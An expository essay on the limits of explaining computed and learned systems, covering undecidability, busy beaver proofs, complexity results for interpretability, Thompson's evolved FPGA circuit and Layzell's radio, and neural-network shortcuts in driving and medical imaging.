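The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it gets its own text as input. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D gets its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

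Henry Gordon Rice (1953) extended the result to almost everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on which output a program gives for each input, not on how the program is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

The proof turns any decider for such a property into a solution to the halting problem. Take the property of sorting every list correctly, and suppose that a program R could always detect it. To find out whether some program M stops on an input $x$, write a new program that does the following:

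1. Take a list.
2. Run M on $x$ and throw away the result.
3. Sort the list by inserting each number into its place.

If M stops on $x$, the new program sorts every list. If M runs forever, the new program never reaches the third step, so it gives no answer. R could therefore determine whether M stops on $x$ by checking whether the new program sorts, and the halting problem would be solvable. The same construction works for any property that a program lacks if it never answers. If a program that never answers has the property, the argument works for the opposite property.

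This rules out a universal checker, but it is still possible to prove that a particular algorithm, such as insertion sort, works. The theorem also doesn't cover an ordinary image network, which always stops because it has a fixed number of layers, and which has a finite number of possible inputs. Someone could in principle test every input, but this is impractical even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, because the number of possible images has 237 digits.

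### Small programs that defeat their readers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined the busy beaver game, a problem that tests whether undecidability only causes trouble for huge or contrived programs. The problem is to find $S(n)$, the number of steps in the longest run among $n$-state Turing machines that eventually stop when they start on a tape of 0s. No program can compute $S(n)$ for every $n$. If one could, anyone could find out whether an $n$-state machine eventually stops on that tape by running it for $S(n)$ steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop.

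The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Marxen and Buntrock's machine showed in 1989 that $S(5)$ is at least 47,176,870, but nobody knew whether another five-state machine would run longer before stopping. Allen Brady, who had proved the value for four states, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five. In spring 2024, mxdys, a pseudonymous member of an online collaboration, released a proof that $S(5)$ is exactly 47,176,870. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, verified every step.

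As Blanchard and colleagues explain, the proof had to cover 181,385,789 machines. The collaborators wrote programs called deciders, each of which can determine whether the machines in a large family ever stop. Most deciders look for a set of situations that a machine can never leave and that does not include stopping. No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so each of these needed its own proof. One of them runs chaotically for more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps before it enters an infinite loop. The formal proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines.

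With six states, the collaborators have met machines that they cannot settle at all. One is called Antihydra, and its fate depends on a sequence of numbers. Start from 8 and keep multiplying by one and a half, rounding down each time:

$$8,\ 12,\ 18,\ 27,\ 40,\ 60,\ 90,\ 135,\ 202,\ 303,\ \ldots$$

Antihydra stops if, at any point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Under a probabilistic model, the chance of this is about $4.84 \times 10^{-224394395}$. But there was no proof when Blanchard and colleagues published their paper in 2025, and they expect one to be very hard to find. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, the unproven claim that the halving and tripling program from the previous section always reaches 1. For another six-state machine, the estimated chance of running forever is three in five.

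The collaborators can read Antihydra's table, simulate it, and explain what it does in terms of these numbers, but they still cannot prove whether it stops. The program fits on one line and was not trained on data, so even a small, untrained program can behave in ways its readers cannot determine. Somewhat larger machines encode famous problems. A machine with 25 states stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Another, with 748 states, stops only if the standard axioms of set theory, called ZF, contradict each other. If they do not, nobody can use them to prove the value of $S(748)$.

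People found these exceptions by looking for difficult cases. The deciders left only 13 of 181 million five-state machines unresolved. Blanchard and colleagues nevertheless predict that nobody will ever prove the value of $S(6)$, though they note that experts have often been wrong about such things.

### Computational irreducibility

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no way of finding out what it will do is much quicker than running it. Marxen and Buntrock's machine is largely reducible, since fourteen calculations replace 47 million steps. But anyone using the rules still has to apply them one after another, and there may be no shortcut.

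In 2024 Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, argued that trained networks are mostly irreducible. He thinks training tries out bits of complicated behaviour until some happen to give the right results, rather than building structured mechanisms, so people should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does. He does expect people to find limited pockets of reducibility, where a short account works.

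Much of Wolfram's evidence comes from systems far simpler than ordinary neural networks. In one experiment, he wanted to assign one of two simple rules to each cell in a grid so that a pattern starting from a single black cell would survive for exactly 50 steps. His program changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. Different runs found different solutions. Most were complicated, and Wolfram could not see any mechanism in them. He could easily construct a simple solution himself by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place, but random changes normally miss that solution.

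Wolfram got a different result when he replaced random changes with a search that always made the best available change. On another problem of this type, starting from a uniform grid, the search slowly found an orderly solution that he describes as very "mechanical". On the harder problem of reproducing a given mathematical function, the same method usually got stuck, whereas random changes worked. How messy a solution is therefore depends partly on the search method as well as the task.

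This is a good reason to expect many learned artefacts to have no tidy design, but it does not show that any particular one lacks a short explanation. Wolfram mostly judges by looking at pictures of the systems as they run, and a person can easily miss a mechanism that way. Marxen and Buntrock's machine was also found by searching for something that merely scored well, but it turned out to work in threes. Wolfram does not prove that any trained network is irreducible. Even if one were, irreducibility would only prevent people from predicting every detail, and they might still be able to explain why the network confuses two kinds of bird.

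### The cost of explaining a finite network

Rice's theorem does not apply to a network with a finite number of inputs, but explaining one could still take far too long. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a tractable way to find one, and most experts believe there is none. Problems complete for the class $\Sigma_2^p$ are probably harder, because even checking a proposed solution seems intractable. Experts consider #P-complete problems, which ask for the number of solutions, harder still.

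In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues used this theory to test the common belief that some kinds of model are easier to interpret than others. They imagined a journal that lets a program accept or reject papers. A rejected author could ask for the smallest change that would have led to acceptance. The author could also ask for the smallest sufficient reason, which is the fewest facts about the paper that guarantee rejection whatever the rest of it is like. Those facts might be that it has more than ten pages and very small type. Or the author could ask how many of the possible papers with certain features the program would accept.

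The XOR network from the previous section is small enough to answer all three. If the inputs are 1 and 0, changing either one reverses the output. Neither input is a sufficient reason alone, because the other could still change the result, so the smallest sufficient reason consists of both. If the first input is fixed at 1, the network returns 1 for one of the two possible values of the second. For models in general, Barceló and colleagues proved the following:

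| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Networks with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the answer | tractable | tractable | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | tractable | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Number of accepted cases | tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For the most part, this supports the belief that networks with hidden layers are harder to explain. Perceptrons do well on the first two questions because their weights and the current input show how much each feature contributes to the decision, so a program can take the most important features first and check whether they are enough. For the third question, exact answers are as hard to get for perceptrons as for deeper networks, but good approximations are tractable only for perceptrons. Decision trees and perceptrons cannot be ranked overall, since each is easier than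 the other on one question. Barceló and colleagues also showed that, under a further unproven assumption and for networks whose weights do not have too many digits, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6.

They do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Their results depend on the questions they chose, and they measure how much work a computer must do, not a person. A perceptron with 10,000 inputs counts as easy even though nobody could follow its calculations, and its smallest sufficient reason might still list thousands of inputs.

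All three questions are about inputs, whereas a mechanistic explanation describes which internal parts produce a behaviour and how. Researchers who want one often begin by looking for a circuit, which is a subset of a network's neurons. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when it runs alone. The XOR network computes $h_1 - 2h_2$. Without $h_2$, the remaining neuron $h_1$ still gives the right answer for three of the four possible input pairs, but when both inputs are 1, it gives 2 instead of 0. A researcher who tested only the other three cases would conclude that $h_2$ does nothing.

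Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size for one particular input. If the circuit has to work for every input, the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. It remains hard when the network has few layers, and finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard under all five notions of approximation they considered. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) had already found that another kind of smallest circuit is similarly hard to find, even approximately.

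Adolfi and colleagues think that the difference between one input and all inputs helps explain why researchers sometimes find circuits that match a network on the test data but fail elsewhere, as $h_1$ does. They also looked for less ambitious goals that a program can reach quickly. One is to find a sufficient circuit and at least one neuron that it needs. A program can do this by removing neurons one at a time. The behaviour is present at the start and gone by the end, so removing some neuron must break it. The circuit just before that removal is sufficient, and the neuron is essential to it.

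The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes components whose absence makes little difference, is good at finding circuits like this and poor at finding the smallest ones. If they are right, users of the method should be able to rely on the circuit for the cases they tested, but they can't assume every neuron in it matters.

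All these hardness results concern methods that must work for every network. Barceló and colleagues show that a network can be built to imitate any logical formula, so a method that could quickly explain all networks would also have to solve logic puzzles of every kind. A network that has learned to recognise birds need not contain anything so difficult. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have a structure that makes them easier to explain, but read the experiments so far as evidence against this. They also point out that the search for a circuit that works on one input can be translated into a standard logic problem, which existing programs often handle well in practice even though its worst cases are hard. Researchers have worked out how parts of some trained networks operate without having a method that works for all networks.

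Lillicrap and Kording suggested looking for a proof that nobody can understand a network trained on a complex task. None of these theorems provides one. A worst-case proof does not rule out a good guess about a particular network. If the guess is a circuit for a single input, one run is enough to check that the circuit gives the right output.

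## Evolved and optimised designs that worked for unknown reasons

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to design an electronic circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He tested every candidate on a real chip instead of simulating it, so the search could exploit any physical behaviour of the silicon, including behaviour that designers normally avoid. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* reports that the final circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time. At that point Thompson could only speculate about how the circuit worked.

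### A circuit with no clock

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of cells that a computer can rewire by writing bits into the chip's memory. Each cell can take signals from its four neighbours, combine them by a simple logical rule such as AND, and send the result on. It can also pass a neighbour's signal on unchanged. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a much larger grid. Each cell has 18 bits of settings, so 1,800 bits describe a whole circuit. There are $2^{1800}$ possible circuits, a number with 542 digits.

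The input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second). The output was supposed to be a steady 5 volts for one frequency and a steady 0 volts for the other. Telling the two apart is easy for a circuit with a clock, or with a capacitor and a resistor to set a time scale, but Thompson provided neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. A cell responds in a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle at 1 kHz lasts a millisecond, more than 100,000 times as long.

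To score a candidate, Thompson's equipment loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

$$\text{fitness} \propto \left|\, k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \,\right|$$

where $i_t$ is the total for burst $t$, $S_1$ contains the five bursts at 1 kHz, and $S_{10}$ contains the five at 10 kHz. Because of the absolute value, a circuit could score well whichever tone it answered with 5 volts.

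Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, which are almost equal, so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. When he set both to 1, small quirks in the measurement gave these useless circuits a slight advantage, and the search never got past them. Earlier attempts, in which he checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had also failed. He concluded that the score must reflect very small improvements, and that devising such a score can be a substantial task.

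The search started from 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. In each generation it kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 others, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. At five seconds a test, 5,000 generations required about two weeks of testing alone. The whole experiment took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else. The best circuit changed as follows:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
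|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost steady 5 volts for 1 kHz only |
| 1,400 | mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | low for 1 kHz, and high with rapid glitches for 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | correct, apart from occasional spikes |
| 4,100 | no visible faults |

Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells are made of transistors that amplify so strongly that their output normally goes all the way to high or low. Designers who follow certain rules can ignore the voltages in between and think in 0s and 1s. One rule lets a signal loop back to a cell that helped produce it, but only at set moments, such as the ticks of a clock. Thompson's circuit had many such loops and no clock, so voltages could vary continuously,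 and a diagram of logic gates might not describe what the circuit did.

### Cells that mattered without being connected

Thompson next tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half the cells and wires. Then he tested cells by clamping them, which means fixing their outputs at 0 or 1. A program repeatedly picked a cell at random, clamped it, and tested the circuit again. If the circuit did worse, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place. This is much like removing neurons from a network one at a time to find a smaller set that still works.

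The program needed help with a few cells in the top-left corner. They had so little influence that clamping any one of them made no measurable difference, but clamping them all together did. Thompson checked these cells by watching the oscilloscope for rare spikes, several minutes at a time. He eventually found that the circuit used only 32 cells.

Surprisingly, some of the cells Thompson could not clamp without affecting the circuit's behaviour had no connected path to the output. Clamping one of these in the top-left corner had a small effect, such as stray pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Clamping another, at the bottom right, badly damaged the circuit's performance. Two active connections passed through that cell, but no other cell used its output. He suggested that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic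 coupling, in which a changing current in one wire disturbs another nearby.

Thompson also tested the circuit at different temperatures. At about 31°C it gave a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kHz, so both test tones were well within its limits. He then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Both changes shifted the limits, and the output for one of the two tones began to jump briefly to the wrong voltage. This makes sense if the circuit's timing relied on the physical properties of its parts, which vary with temperature. The circuit worked perfectly within the range of about 10 degrees to which the chip had been exposed during the search.

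Finally, Thompson loaded the last generation into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had performed best in the original region lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the search had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, the best circuit again got worse, but another one worked perfectly.

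People often tell a stronger version of this story. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), says that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. But Thompson found that it worked over a range of 10 degrees, with only occasional errors somewhat beyond it. The collection is right that the circuit depended on peculiarities of its piece of silicon, but the circuit was not useless elsewhere. Its performance fell by 7% in a new region, and when Thompson later tried it on another chip of the same type, it worked less well but did not fail completely. The collection also attributes the effect of the unconnected cells to electromagnetic coupling, which was one of Thompson's guesses in his original paper. He found a better explanation a few years later.

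### Tracing the signals

In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell, who was also at Sussex, published an analysis that explained most of the circuit. They first assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram. The circuit had three parts, A, B and C, each containing loops, and part C produced the output.

The diagram showed that a high input breaks every loop in A and B. An AND gate with a 0 on either input always outputs 0, and an OR gate with a 1 on either input always outputs 1. When the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of such gates fixes every value in A and B within 20 nanoseconds, and the values stay constant until the input goes low again.

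Thompson and Layzell then noticed that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low. The new output depended on how long the input had just been high, not on how long it stayed low. A 1 kHz square wave stays high for 500 microseconds at a time, and a 10 kHz wave for 50. The output went high after a single short pulse and low after a single long one, and it settled within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

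This made the circuit harder to explain. Something in the chip had to keep a record of how long a pulse had lasted, but according to the diagram the gates were idle for almost the whole pulse. Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity by measuring the power consumption, which dropped to its resting level during a pulse. They also connected internal signals to an outside pin one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they managed to observe every loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart, and they saw no activity during the pulses. Very brief glitches might have died out before reaching the pin, so they also built a glitch detector from two cells on the chip itself, but it detected none.

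They also simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, and built it from separate small chips that imitated the way the FPGA implements its gates. Neither version could distinguish the tones. The timing therefore depended on some property of the FPGA that their models left out.

Thompson and Layzell found another clue in the first ancestor that had responded at all to the frequency of the input. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. The circuit it descended from always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations between them had changed only details such as where a cell got an input that it did not use.

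Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations inside part A of the final circuit. When a pulse ends and the loops start up again, A oscillates in one of two ways, depending on the length of the pulse. Within about the first 100 nanoseconds, parts B and C turn this difference into a steady high or low output. For this to work, the signals from A have to reach B and C with the right delays. The unconnected cells were all on or next to the paths of these signals. When they varied the delays in a simulation of this part of the process, Thompson and Layzell got much the same faults as when they interfered with those cells on the chip, so the cells had been fine-tuning the delays.

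They could not explain why A starts in one way after 50 microseconds and in another after 500. They ruled out activity in the circuit, heating of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that some part of the chip has an unintended ability to store charge, known as parasitic capacitance, and slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. But they could not confirm this, and Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, still call parasitic capacitance only a possibility.

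Thompson and Layzell did not know the circuit's timing mechanism, but they could still assess whether it was likely to fail later. Some circuits with loops behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change with no outside cause. A genetic algorithm tests each candidate only briefly, and a five-second test would almost never reveal this problem. But in Thompson's circuit, the input forces the gates into a stable, predictable state during each high half-cycle, at least 1,000 times a second. This leaves little opportunity for trouble to build up in the loops, so Thompson and Layzell judged such failures highly unlikely.

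That argument is good, but it does not cover ageing or overheating, and it may not fully cover the unexplained effect, which must carry information while the gates are idle. Still, it shows that people can have some basis for predicting what a system will do without fully understanding it. Thompson and Layzell did not know how the circuit measured time, but they knew enough about the rest to rule out most ways it might suddenly go wrong.

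### The evolved radio

Layzell had similar difficulties with a different device. He built a board on which a computer could connect ordinary electronic parts in almost any arrangement by opening and closing switches. He tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, using ten transistors on this board and no capacitors.

Bird and Layzell explain that ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation would have given the search no way to tell better circuits from worse ones. Layzell therefore also rewarded circuits for producing a strong output, even if it was only noise. The equipment measured each circuit 20 times at 100-microsecond intervals, for a total of two milliseconds.

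Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also got high scores, but when Layzell examined them on an oscilloscope, their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which happened to be stable enough for two milliseconds to earn a good score. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected through an open switch with a very high resistance. Many of these circuits also reacted when somebody put a hand near them, as one would expect with such a sensitive input.

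These circuits, sometimes presented as a clever solution, were failed oscillators that passed a weak test, and a longer measurement might have caught them. Bird and Layzell could explain how these circuits worked, but they found it hard to work out how the real oscillators did. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30%. A simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance they expected did not oscillate. The switches almost certainly played a part, but the researchers could measure only the signals going in and out of them.

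Some other oddities were easier to explain. In earlier experiments, several circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. He suspected that current was flowing through the oscilloscope to ground. He confirmed this by adding a resistor in its place in a simulation, where the circuit then worked.

Some oscillators ran well until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, and then they stopped. They worked again when Layzell reloaded them, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuits needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that arose only from that sequence. A tiny disturbance in the power supply was apparently enough to upset it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it as directly as the one about the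 oscilloscope.

### Surprises in simulated worlds

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio. Anyone simulating a circuit must decide in advance which features of the surroundings can affect it, and nobody would have thought to include the computers across the room. A simulated search is limited to the physics that people have programmed. This should make the results easier to explain, because the complete "physics" can be read. It does not make them easy to predict, since the program may contain mistakes or consequences that its programmers have not noticed.

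Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve control software for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. A landing plane hooks onto a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums to stop the plane quickly but gently. Feldt expected a long search but got nearly perfect scores almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

He found no bug in the genetic algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved programs were applying a force too large for the computer to store as a number. Such numbers can roll over to zero, like a car's mileage counter after its highest reading. The simulator then recorded no force on the plane or the pilot and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have been disastrous. The results were inexplicable only as long as people assumed that the score measured a good landing.

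Babak Hodjat was testing a computing platform on the standard problem of finding a set of rules for selecting one of several input signals and passing it on. The search produced a solution with fewer rules than seemed possible. The experimenters suspected a mistake in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible case. It was right every time, but they still did not know why it worked.

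Hodjat's solution worked because the platform evaluated the rules in a fixed order. The courier's price list from the section on linearity also relies on order. Its rule for parcels going abroad can leave out the weight limit only because an earlier rule already excludes heavy parcels. Hodjat's solution seemed too short because people had counted the rules and ignored their order, which contained some of the information.

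Having all the code does not guarantee an explanation. Researchers at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary method to set the weights of a neural network that plays the Atari game Q*bert. The network found a sequence of moves that completes the first level without starting the next. The platforms then blink, and the player collects points until the time limit. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues say that the reason the game fails to advance is unknown, and that even the developers of the original game, which was a different version, did not know about the bug. Somebody with the code and enough patience could presumably find the cause.

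These anecdotes cannot show how often such results occur. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 that they considered among the best. Stories with neat explanations are more enjoyable to tell, so the collection probably also exaggerates how often people find an explanation.

### Wireless chips that look random

A more recent example comes from the design of wireless chips. On 30 December 2024, *Nature Communications* published a study by researchers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, who had combined a neural network with an evolutionary search. News coverage made much of a remark by Kaushik Sengupta, the Princeton professor who led the work. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* takes its headline from the remark, in which he also says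 that the structures "look randomly shaped".

Engineers usually design this kind of structure by choosing an arrangement of standard elements and adjusting its dimensions until it behaves as required, according to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper from Princeton. In inverse design, the engineer specifies the behaviour and a program searches for a shape. Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, divide the surface of an antenna into small units so that the program can produce almost any shape. They hoped to find designs that people would not think of and that might perform better than those based on templates.

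*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* summarises how researchers designed the 2024 chips. They represented each design as a grid of black and white pixels, from 10 by 10 for a structure 200 micrometres wide to 25 by 25 for one 500 micrometres wide. They simulated many of these patterns to calculate how each structure would scatter and radiate electromagnetic waves. They then trained a neural network for each size to predict these properties from the pixels alone.

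The search started with 4,000 random patterns. The network predicted how each would behave, and a program selected those closest to the desired behaviour and altered them at random to make 4,000 new ones. This cycle repeated for several rounds. The network saved time by replacing a slow calculation for each candidate. The team could design a structure 300 micrometres wide in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

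The researchers then manufactured some of the designs, and their measured performance was similar to the networks' predictions. This is the most important result for deciding whether to trust the method, because a search can exploit errors in a neural network just as Feldt's exploited an error in his simulator. The measurements showed that this had not happened in the chips they made, but not how often it happens among all the designs the search can produce.

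Live Science says that many of the designs did not work, but gives no figure. SciTechDaily says only that the AI can produce faulty arrangements as well as efficient ones, and that it may include elements that don't work. Both quote Sengupta as saying that human designers still have to correct pitfalls. These accounts suggest that the team built a small number of successful chips with a method that also produces bad designs at an unknown rate.

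Live Science also claims that it is unclear how the designs were produced. That is wrong, since the procedure takes only a few sentences to describe. People lack an explanation of the finished shapes in terms that a designer would recognise. Uday Khankhoje, a co-author, said more carefully in a comment that appears on a MathWorks blog that the devices "run counter to the usual rules of thumb and human intuition", which a device can do while still obeying well-understood physics.

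### Unknown physics and unfamiliar design

The wireless chips and Thompson's circuit are therefore mysterious in different ways. Nobody could calculate the behaviour of Thompson's circuit, because no model of it included the effect that kept time. The simulation and the copy made from separate parts both failed. The only way to find out what the circuit would do under new conditions was to test it. The same was true of most of Layzell's oscillators.

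The physics of the wireless chips was known from the start. The training examples came from software that calculates how electromagnetic waves behave around a given shape, whether the shape looks random or orderly. An engineer who worries that a manufacturing error might leave out one pixel can remove it from the design and run the calculation again. But the engineer can't point to a corner of the pattern and say that it is there to block a particular frequency, as would be possible with a standard filter. In the previous section's terms, people can predict what the chip will do but can't say what each part does.

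There may be little more to explain about the individual parts. The procedure scores the pattern as a whole and does not reward it for having parts with separate functions. Thompson made the same point about his circuit. Human designers break a problem into parts and restrict how the parts interact because otherwise they could not manage the calculations. A search that only tests complete designs does not have to do this. The resulting design may still work on a simple principle, as the five-state Turing machine did, but there is no particular reason to expect one.

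These chips also differ less from ordinary ones than the headline suggests. Live Science notes that engineers optimise existing designs by trial and error, partly because a human often cannot fully understand what happens inside such a chip. People understand a conventional design better because it starts from parts with known functions, but their understanding may become less complete as they adjust the dimensions to make everything work together.

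Researchers have used computer search in other areas where the physics is well understood. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) concerns instruments that detect tiny distortions of space by sending laser light along different paths and comparing the beams. Physicists can calculate how light travels through an arrangement of mirrors and lasers even if they would never have thought of that arrangement. As with the wireless chips, the question about a strange detector design would therefore be whether people can find an idea in it that they can use elsewhere.

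For the chips, this may not matter much in practice. Engineers value a design principle partly because it helps them with the next design, but somebody who needs a filter for a different frequency can run the search again. According to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025), Sengupta is to direct a project with a grant of nearly 10 million dollars to automate more of the design work, which he describes as "fundamentally handcrafted". He also hopes that automation will lead to new architectures. Whether other engineers could use these architectures without the search program depends on whether somebody works out why they perform well.

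## Neural networks whose correct answers nobody could explain

Engineers could calculate how the Princeton wireless chips would behave because they already had equations for electromagnetic waves. There are no such equations for determining a patient's sex from a photograph of the inside of the eye. If a neural network can do this, its accuracy on new photographs may be the only evidence that they contain information about sex. A network's correct answer is unexplained if nobody, including the people who trained the network, can say which properties of the input the answer depends on.

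Researchers who investigate an unexplained correct answer may find a real regularity that people had missed, or they may find a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data for reasons unrelated to the task. If they find neither, they can't tell from the test score which one the network used, because both raise it.

### Roadside grass and hospital X-rays

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive a Humvee, as Scientific American's 2016 article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts. A camera filmed the road while Pomerleau drove, and the network learned to steer as he did. After a few minutes of training he would let it take over. This went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved to one side, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash.

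The weights were little help in finding the cause, because what a network has learned is spread over many connections. Pomerleau instead tested how the network responded to a wide range of images. He found that it had been using the grass beside the road to work out the road's direction, so the appearance of the bridge disrupted its output.

This shortcut worked on the roads where Pomerleau had trained the network. The bridge was a case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those that arise in use. The article relies on what he remembered 25 years later and gives no figures, but the explanation is specific and would be easy to check. Pomerleau learned which feature mattered but not how the weights detected it, so the explanation is not mechanistic, though knowing the feature was probably enough to prevent another swerve.

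The swerve was obvious, but a shortcut in a medical network is easier to overlook because the test images often come from the same hospitals as the training images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues studied X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

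One network, trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays than in the NIH ones, and a network could identify which of the two places an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

A simple example shows how much this can help. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, compared with 10 of 1,000 from another. A program that gave every X-ray from the first hospital the same high score, and every X-ray from the second the same low one, would get an AUC of 0.78 without examining a single lung. (This counts a tie as half a success.)

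Zech and colleagues tested whether their networks exploited such differences by changing the proportion of pneumonia cases from each hospital. When the proportions were equal, a network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from its own hospitals. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher at those hospitals but not in Indiana. This is strong evidence that part of the original score came from recognising the hospital, though not all of it, since 0.815 is still well above guessing. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, notes that some networks for detecting COVID-19 also learned which institution an image came from.

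### Sex differences in the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Doctors use these photographs to look for disease, but could not tell from them whether a patient was male or female. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

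A shortcut like the one in the pneumonia study seems unlikely here, because the network scored 0.97 on two different groups of new patients. One was mostly white volunteers in Britain without diabetes, and the other was mostly Hispanic patients with diabetes in the United States, whose clinics used several kinds of camera. Clinics also have no obvious reason to photograph men and women differently.

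The networks predicted some other things less well. Their age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 for always guessing the average age. For body-mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, the typical error was 3.29, compared with 3.62 for guessing the average. Some predictions may also depend on others, because a network that can detect age and sex can make a fair guess at anything that varies with them. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, using photographs from 3,000 people in Qatar.

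To find out what the predictions were based on, Poplin and colleagues produced attention maps, which highlight the areas of an image that contribute most to a prediction. For predictions of sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc. But the maps came from smaller, weaker networks that the team had trained separately, so they may not apply to the network that scored 0.97. The maps also show only which area mattered, not whether the disc is larger, paler or rounder in men.

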